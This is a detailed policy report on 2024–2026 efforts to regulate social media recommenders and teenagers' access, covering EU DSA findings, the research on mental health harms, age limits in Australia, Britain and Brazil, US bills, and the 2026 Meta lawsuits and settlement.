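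On 6 February 2026, almost two years after opening the case, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the law. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) noted that optional user controls might not be enough.

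A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. That would be about €1.8 billion based on the Members' Research Service's estimate of TikTok's own 2025 turnover, or roughly $11 billion based on what its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to earn (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

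The European Commission treated Meta in much the same way on 10 July, about 26 months after the start date PPC Land gives for the case. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faults Meta's assessment of the risks to users' well-being. SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* lists the changes the Commission wants, including a recommender less oriented towards engagement. Facebook's staff had proposed a similar change before the leak. The Commission had made a finding about children under 13 earlier in 2026, and on 3 December it added one on scam advertisements, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

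The most direct test of the rules on recommenders is the preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 on TikTok's "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed responds to interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more of them. Each video may be acceptable on its own, so removing posts that break the rules would not solve the problem. YouTube's critics made a similar complaint in 2018, but the legal question here is whether the company studied the risk and acted on it, which does not require proof that any particular viewer came to harm.

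Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment and found that it gave a single rating to a broad category of "online engagement risks", which ranged from dangerous challenges to extended use. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard, a set of "dispersion" models, is meant to stop the feed from showing too many similar videos in a row, but TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules. Isola points out that removals do not measure whether someone is still being shown a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

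None of these findings is final. The companies can inspect the files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. By early December 2026, the Commission had fined no social network over how its feed ranks posts. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the X fine as the first under the act. The fine came almost two years after proceedings began, based on the start date in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, according to *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026).

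Online shops received the larger fines, including a record €550 million for AliExpress (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Temu's fine involved a recommender, though. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a survey by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own system amplified illegal products. Temu must now examine this under the plan the Commission accepted in October (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Shops are easier targets because a regulator can buy a toy and test whether it is safe.

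US pressure may also have slowed the European Commission's cases against American companies, though the Commission kept issuing findings. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate from entering the country.

Campaigners disagree about whether stricter enforcement would be enough. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has, after users of X's chatbot Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules because companies can otherwise keep making small adjustments. The Commission is preparing a Digital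 Fairness Act that may cover autoplay and infinite scroll.

A Dutch court has so far gone further than the Commission on the feed itself. In October 2025, after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, judges in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users an easy way to choose a feed without profiling and to remember their choice, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back. Meta said it would appeal. The right the court enforced was already in the Commission's December 2020 proposal.

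## New laws on teenagers and social media

Legislators have done far more about teenagers on social media than about the Rohingya or the audience for extremist videos on YouTube. Britain, Australia and Brazil have national laws in force, at least 20 US states have passed their own, and the European Commission proposed a new regulation in September 2026. Researchers still argue about how much social media harms teenagers, and they have hardly begun to test whether keeping teenagers off it helps.

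### What the researchers disagree about

The best-known case against social media is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), a bestseller by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Depression, anxiety and self-harm have risen among teenagers in many Western countries since the early 2010s, especially among girls, and Haidt blames this on teenagers' social lives moving onto smartphones. The psychologist Jean Twenge has made a similar argument since 2017. Their critics include Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and the psychologists Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Amy Orben of Cambridge. The critics accept that some teenagers come to harm online, but think the average effect is too small, and the direction of causation too uncertain, to explain a mental health crisis.

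Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, looking only at social media, girls and mental health, and found a correlation of about 0.2, or 4% of the variation. Both results can be right, because the first averages in television and other harmless pastimes, while the second covers only the group with the strongest link.

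A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues has the same problem. It is famous for finding a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, point out that it also found correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. They also argue that averages hide how the heaviest users fare. Among 14-year-old girls in Britain, those who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour.

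None of these correlations shows which came first. Odgers has argued that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Studies that follow the same children over time can partly test this. Teague and colleagues pooled more than 150 of them in JAMA Pediatrics in March 2026, and found that more digital media use was associated with modest declines in children's mental health and development. IFP (2026), a research digest at New York University, describes the declines as most pronounced for social media. The link with depression was strongest in early adolescence, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. In 2022, Orben and colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. The two camps disagree less about younger teenagers than their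 public quarrel suggests.

### What happens when people cut back

Experiments can settle the direction of cause because researchers randomly choose who has to cut back. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and estimated a benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Later reviews have mostly found a small benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and estimated that restriction improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). For depression alone, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) found a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations across ten trials, and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) found one of 0.22 across 35 studies.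 But a review led by Laura Lemahieu of the University of Antwerp found no benefit from giving up social media completely, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

An effect of 0.17 standard deviations is small. If well-being follows a bell curve, someone who cut back would feel better than someone who did not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if cutting back did nothing. Burnell and colleagues concluded that their result gave "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch cite the same review as evidence of consistent improvement, and argue that small effects add up across millions of teenagers. The 2026 review estimates that a short-term reduction in use worldwide could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate is largely speculative, because it extrapolates from trials that mostly lasted one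 to three weeks and recruited people of college age.

The effect of a break from social media may depend on its length. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's studies for this reason in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. Haidt and Rausch report that the reanalysis found breaks of under a week made people feel worse (by 0.175 standard deviations) and longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156). Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by length.

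A more serious limitation for policy is that none of the 40 restriction experiments collected by Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. The average restriction lasted about 16 days. In eight of the experiments people felt worse after cutting back, and eight others found no effect, even though participants knew which group they were in and many expected to feel better. Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* reports that some of the researchers declared ties to companies in the sector. Haidt, for his part, campaigns for age limits.

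Trials in which individuals quit social media may also miss what a law would do, because everyone else stays online. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most of the campus would quit too, students were willing to pay to quit. An age limit could therefore help more than the trials suggest if it kept 14-year-olds off the platforms, and less if most of them ignored it.

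Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of what happened when a new technology reached some places before others. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after fast broadband arrived, most of all among young people and women, but broadband also brought streaming and online games. The study that best isolates social media followed Facebook's spread across US colleges between 2004 and 2006 and found more symptoms of mental illness soon after Facebook arrived on a campus. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so a recommender probably did not cause those symptoms.

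Researchers argue much less about harms such as sexual harassment and bullying. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million. The correct product is about 5.1 million, and the survey covered a much narrower age group. The true number could be far lower and still be alarming. But strangers mostly reach children through messages and contact features, so changing the feed would only partly address this harm.

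There is fairly good evidence that heavy social media use makes some young people a little more depressed. The evidence that social media caused the rise in mental illness during the 2010s is weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on whether an age limit improves mental health.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, took her own life in November 2017. Her family found a great deal of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on her social media accounts. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped to kill her. Within days, ministers demanded action from the companies, and in February Instagram announced that it would ban graphic images of self-harm.

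In April 2019 the British government published its white paper on online harms, which proposed a duty of care. The white paper came soon after the publicity about the Russell family's story, but a proposal was already well advanced by then. The government had published a consultation on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly died, and had promised legislation in May 2018. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former official, had been developing the duty of care for the Carnegie UK Trust since early 2018.

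The bill then took more than four years, during which Britain had four prime ministers. The inquest into Molly's death took place during this period, in September 2022, and produced better evidence about recommenders than any other official inquiry into a single death. In the six months before she died, Molly saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them were about depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions for more posts about depression, and one of its executives admitted that the site had not been safe. A Meta executive defended some of the Instagram posts as safe for teenagers.

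The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to binges of such material, some of which Molly had not asked for. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression "and the negative effects of online content". Coroners decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, a much lower standard of proof than scientists require for a general claim about teenagers. But his question was also narrower, because he had one girl's records and did not have to determine how often the same thing happens to others.

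Some parts of the final act can be traced to the case with more confidence than the act as a whole. In November 2022, two months after the inquest, the government announced that it would add a new offence of encouraging self-harm. Another section lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, obtain information from platforms about a dead child's online activity at a coroner's request. Ian Russell and other bereaved parents had campaigned for this after waiting years for companies to release data. Both provisions closely address the harm, much as the new-drug section of the 1938 act addressed the elixir deaths.

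The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children have applied since July 2025. Platforms must use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under Ofcom's code, services whose recommender feeds pose a medium or high risk to children must also filter this material out of children's feeds. They can still rank whatever remains to maximise engagement.

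Less than a year after these duties took effect, the government decided they were not enough. On 15 June 2026 it announced that it would ban under-16s from services such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Atherton, Hanckel and colleagues expect the ban to begin in early 2027 (*Young People and Social Media Bans*). Officials had been testing three restrictions with teenagers aged 13 to 17: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and removing the apps. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* describes this work as exploratory, and researchers were still interviewing participants when the prime minister announced the ban. Ian Russell had argued against a ban earlier in the year and wanted the government to enforce the existing law more firmly.

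### Australia's age limit

Australia passed a national age limit for social media less than three months after the government promised one. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he took up the issue after his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. News Corp newspapers campaigned for an age limit, and in September 2024 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national one. In October, more than 140 researchers and other experts signed a letter calling an age limit too blunt. In November, a parliamentary committee that had studied social media for months published its final report without recommending one.

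The Australian government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024, and parliament passed it eight days later. The Senate's inquiry into the bill accepted submissions for about one day and received some 15,000. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they do not. Children and parents face no penalty. The age limit has applied since 10 December 2025 to ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X.

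The government soon reported that companies had closed almost 5 million accounts. According to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026), the government had not fined any company by mid-June. The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many children left, since one child can hold several accounts and open new ones.

Surveys give a better idea of compliance. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned more than 4,000 people for a two-year evaluation (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). Three months after the age limit took effect, account ownership among children aged 10 to 15 had fallen from 52% to 42%. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) calls the drop statistically significant for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular. But more than eight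 in ten children still used social media. Most used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about what they were doing (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Study*, 2026).

A University of Newcastle study in New South Wales reached a similar result by a different method, following 408 adolescents from before the limit until three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that over 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account, and up to 29% used somebody else's. Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures show. However, the sample is small,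 and the older group is an imperfect comparison because social media use usually rises with age.

Both studies cover the first three months, when companies were still introducing age checks, and neither can show whether the limit has improved mental health. The government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is partly reasonable, since many people under 18 drink and few Australians want to abolish the drinking age. But a drinking age is hard to evade in a shop, while early evidence suggests that online age checks are fairly easy to evade.

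### The countries that followed

By July 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to an AFP tally in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Three months later, Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions, seven with bans in force, and eleven that had passed or implemented national restrictions of some kind.

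Perrino and colleagues at the Internet Society also found that governments tend to prefer rules on safe design to complete bans. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Canada introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let a new regulator bar under-16s from a service unless the company showed that it could remove certain harmful content. Other countries have had more trouble carrying out a ban than passing one. Malaysia's took effect in June, but companies objected to checking government identity documents, and the government postponed it to January 2027.

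France started before Australia, with a 2023 law requiring parental consent for users under 15, but the law never took effect because it conflicted with EU rules. The National Assembly approved a ban for under-15s in January 2026, and the Senate then narrowed it to the most harmful platforms. In July the European Commission told France that the proposed ban conflicted with the DSA, because only the EU can require platforms to enforce age limits. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that same month that France had already become the first EU country to adopt a ban, while the AFP tally listed the bill as still in parliament. Perrino's October list of national laws does not include France. Denmark, which announced an under-15 limit in October 2025, faces the same legal constraint.

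Brazil is the clearest case of a scandal quickly leading to a law, and the scandal concerned a recommender. On 6 August 2025 a YouTuber known as Felca posted a video about adults who exploit children for views. In it he opened a new Instagram account and showed how the feed began to fill with sexualised images of children after he engaged with a few such posts. Tens of millions of people watched the video. Two weeks after its release the Chamber of Deputies passed a child protection bill, and President Lula signed it on 17 September. The video sped up a bill that a senator had introduced in 2022.

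The Brazilian law has applied since March 2026. It requires users under 16 to link their accounts to a guardian's, requires services to verify users' ages rather than just ask for them, and bans infinite scroll and autoplay for minors. It therefore restricts both access and some of the features that keep people watching.

### The European proposal

In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, members of the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media across the EU and a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already promised an expert panel, which met three times between March and June 2026 and reported on 13 July.

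The panel was unimpressed by Australia's results. It recommended a lower limit of 13, and its co-chairs stressed that restricting access is not enough unless the services change too. *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Under the DSA, regulators must show that a platform has broken its duties, whereas the panel would make platforms show that they are safe before admitting children. Features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommenders tuned for maximum engagement would be off by default.

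The Commission's proposal of 17 September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, follows much of this advice. Children under 13 could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts inside a parent's, with restricted contacts and a cap of an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). From 15, children could open an account on their own (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The largest platforms would have to remove infinite scroll, night-time notifications and "profiling-based recommender feeds" for all users under 18 (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*).

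The last of these would go further than anything in the DSA and, for minors, further than Schaldemose's abandoned plan to turn profiling off by default. The Parliament and national governments still have to agree, and some members of the Parliament want a higher age. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the existing DSA guidelines on minors already advise platforms to change their recommenders so that children do not get stuck in rabbit holes, but these guidelines are not binding.

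### State laws on design and feeds

American states were early to regulate design for children, partly by copying Britain. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, had gotten a 2018 British law amended to require a design code for services likely to attract children. California adopted its own Age-Appropriate Design Code in September 2022 with support from Kidron's charity, 5Rights. As enacted, it required companies to give children high privacy settings by default and to assess whether their algorithms and other features could harm children. Courts have prevented it from taking full effect.

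New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in June 2024, targets the recommender itself. It bars platforms from showing users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The act defines this as a feed that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Platforms may still show posts from accounts the child follows and results the child searched for, so a platform could comply with a chronological feed. Platforms must also stop notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6am. The ban takes effect only 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025, 15 months after the law passed.

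California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024. It adds limits on notifications during school hours, and from January 2027 it requires companies to work out which users are minors. Until then it covers only users a company actually knows are under 18.

These two laws are the closest American legislators have come to regulating ranking itself. Neither law bans ranking or requires proof that a feed has harmed a particular child. Companies can still use their recommenders for children whose parents consent, and this exception may be large if most parents agree.

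Other states have focused on access. At least 20 have enacted laws restricting minors' use of social media, according to Brookings' *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution*, though courts have blocked or suspended several of them.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate hearings with Haugen, introduced KOSA in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. It would also let minors turn off personalised recommendations. Civil liberties groups objected that officials could use this duty to suppress material they disliked, such as information for gay and transgender teenagers. In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed the enforcement powers of state attorneys general.

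In January 2024, Zuckerberg told senators that research had not shown social media to cause worse mental health. According to Haidt and Rausch, he cited a National Academies of Sciences report that relied on Hancock's review. Six months later, the Senate passed KOSA together with a children's privacy bill by 91 votes to 3. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but Republican leaders worried about its effect on free speech and never brought it to a vote. The bill expired in January 2025, and its sponsors reintroduced it that May.

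The package that the House passed in June 2026 would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" instead of imposing a duty of care. It also covers different harms from the Senate's bill. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive practices that cost children money. Hardly anyone disputes these harms, while depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which scientists argue about, are missing. This may be a coincidence, since the main objections to the Senate's list concerned free speech.

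After a late compromise, the House bill would require controls to limit features that encourage compulsive use and would allow states to pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Several senators still called the package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). When the Senate committee approved KOSA in August, the bill had 76 co-sponsors, enough to overcome a filibuster. But when Blumenthal tried to pass it that autumn by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes the duty of care as a red line for members of both chambers.

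An American age limit has done no better. In September 2026 a House committee replaced Representative Erin Houchin's proposed ban for under-16s with a rule requiring parental consent before platforms process their data. By mid-November senators were hoping to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill, to which they had attached a measure that would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The measure did not include KOSA. In early December 2026, nearly five years after KOSA was introduced, neither it nor the House package was law, and both would expire when that Congress ended in January.

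### Why disputed science produced so much law

Governments did not wait for the research. Britain announced its ban ten days before the University of Newcastle released its results and more than six weeks before eSafety's survey came out. The EU's panel did use the Australian evidence, which probably affected the form of the Commission's proposal more than the decision to make one.

Pressure from parents is a more likely explanation for these laws. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of American parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. In Britain, 55% of people aged 16 to 24 thought life would be better if under-16s could not use social media. Worried parents live in every constituency and vote for all parties. Bereaved parents such as Ian Russell lived in the same country as the legislators, spoke the same language, and could talk to ministers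 and journalists for years, which no Rohingya refugee could do.

Haidt and Rausch defend acting before the science is settled. They argue that if social media is safe, an age limit will have made children wait a few years, whereas if it is dangerous, doing nothing will have harmed millions. They therefore ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, the preponderance of the evidence. Odgers and her colleagues think a mistaken ban would do more harm than Haidt and Rausch suggest, because it could push children onto services with fewer protections or cut them off from friends. In the 2025 Pew survey, 52% of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. The disagreement is partly about values, so more experiments would not end it.

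An age limit also appeals to legislators because it doesn't require a theory of how feeds cause depression. Perrino calls such bans easy to explain and politically attractive. A minister who proposes one can point to the age limit on alcohol and doesn't have to define an addictive algorithm. The content-removal laws passed after the Christchurch attack had a similar advantage.

Fewer governments also reached this conclusion independently than the number of laws suggests. Several copied Australia, and most acted within two years of the same bestselling book. Perrino adds that political or security concerns also drove restrictions in a minority of countries. China, which appears in both tallies, began limiting minors' time on online games in 2019 and controls the internet for many other reasons.

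### Access or recommenders

The laws and proposals differ in how far they would change what a teenager sees.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Access | Feed or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Children's duties in force since July 2025 | Age checks for the most harmful content | Filter that content out of children's feeds |
| Australia's age limit | In force since December 2025 | No accounts under 16 | No rule |
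| Brazil's child protection law | In force since March 2026 | Under-16 accounts linked to a guardian's | No infinite scroll or autoplay for minors |
| New York and California feed laws | Enacted in 2024 | No limit | Parental consent for personalised feeds |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | No accounts under 13, limited ones at 13 and 14 | No profiling-based feeds for minors |
| KOSA | Approved by a Senate committee | No limit | Duty of care over design; option to turn off personalisation |
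| House package | Passed by the House | No limit | Controls on features that encourage compulsive use |

The national age limits are the most visible of these measures. Australia's law, the closest to a pure age limit, does not require platforms to change their recommenders for users who have turned 16. Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Interface, whom Schaefer interviewed, fears that age limits will weaken the pressure on companies to redesign their services for everyone. Her concern is plausible, since a company that can say it has no child users has less reason to change a feature because it harms children.

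Age limits may reduce exposure to recommenders if children obey them, but most Australian children were still using the services after three months. Some had given a false age or borrowed an adult's account. Instagram and other services base their teenage settings on the age they have on file, so a 14-year-old who poses as an adult loses those protections and gets the adult feed.

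## What the courts did: lawsuits, settlements and laws struck down

Congress has not regulated recommenders, but by the end of February 2027 Meta must limit American teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook unless a parent allows more. Meta agreed to the limit in a settlement with state attorneys general, which a federal judge made binding in August 2026. American courts have thus produced rules for teenagers that Congress could not agree on. They have also blocked many state laws and rejected lawsuits that victims of terrorism and mass violence brought over recommendations.

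### Suing over the product

Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts, so a teenager who sued Instagram because posts about dieting had made her ill would normally lose before trial. Lawyers for injured teenagers therefore argued that the harm came from the design of the companies' products, including endless feeds, late-night notifications and weak age checks. By the same reasoning, a car maker is liable for bad brakes even though someone else was driving.

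The argument had already worked once, in 2021, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Snap had built the filter itself, and the danger did not depend on anything users posted.

Thousands of families and school districts then sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Most of the federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, who ruled on the claims feature by feature in November 2023. She allowed claims over poor parental controls, weak age checks, filters that alter faces and accounts that are hard to delete to proceed. But she held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims over endless feeds, the lack of default time limits, and algorithms that encourage addictive use, because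 fixing these would change how the companies publish users' posts.

State attorneys general could also sue for deception, since Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements. They argued that Meta had told parents its services were safe when its own research suggested otherwise. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' investigation to the 2021 newspaper reports that began with the Facebook Files. The states opened the investigation in November 2021 and sued in October 2023. By then they could also demand documents from Meta, and they relied heavily on its internal research and communications (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

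Meta asked the courts to dismiss all the claims, citing Section 230. When the trial judge refused, Meta appealed, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had no jurisdiction at that stage. The states' case went to trial and ended without an appeals court deciding whether Section 230 covered it.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law thousands of times and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and collected the sexual messages that adults sent them. New Mexico had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026), which opposed the suit as a threat to privacy and encrypted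 messaging.

A jury in Los Angeles reached a verdict the next day in the first of the individual cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other users had posted. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and run their services and had failed to warn of the dangers, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s mental health problems. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

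Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million, which the company takes in about every 11 minutes at its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The verdict mattered because many similar cases were waiting and because it showed that jurors could blame a service's design for one person's depression. Like the coroner in Molly Russell's case, the jurors judged only one person's history.

In August the New Mexico judge decided a second phase of the case, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that damages the health or safety of a whole community. A judge who finds a public nuisance can make the defendant pay to repair the damage. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day. The order also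 required warnings on the platforms and restricted Meta's AI chatbots.

### The settlement of 26 August 2026

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the first plaintiffs. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety in its product design. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began defending the company's record a week later. Meta settled the next day, before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) stresses that Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the case produced no finding about how Instagram affected its users.

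Reports of the Meta settlement give different totals because there were two agreements. In the larger one, Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas signed its own agreement the same day for more than $1 billion, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* describes. Together they are worth up to about $18 billion and cover 48 states. Florida stayed out, as did New Mexico, which had already won its case.

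Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement "weak" and said the state would not be bought off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. In October Uthmeier asked a state court to order Meta to check users' ages and curb addictive features, arguing that the settlement proved the company could do both (Law360, *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). A state that holds out can cite the terms other states won without giving up its own claims, but it has to pay for its own trial and may lose.

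The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) calls it a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says a parent can lift it. The apps must pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. By default, they must also block teenagers from midnight to 6am and send them no notifications during school hours or between 10pm and 7am. Meta must hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, improve its age checks and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

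Meta also has to let teenagers choose a feed without personalisation and turn off autoplay, and parents can impose either setting. These are the only terms that directly affect the recommender, and EPIC notes that they leave the engagement-driven feed as the default and allow Meta to keep collecting the data behind it. EPIC adds that many of the other terms repeat features Meta already claimed to offer. A court can now enforce those terms, which it could not do when they were only company promises.

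Gonzalez Rogers pressed the lawyers on the details at a hearing and approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months from the day after the approval to make the product changes, so there is no evidence yet about how many teenagers will get round them.

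### Paying states to recruit Meta's rivals

Nearly $5 billion of the money depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar restrictions and make payments of their own. If they do, the limit drops to one hour a day on each platform and the night-time block grows to nine hours. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. The argument is reasonable, and restrictions on its rivals would also protect Meta from losing users to them.

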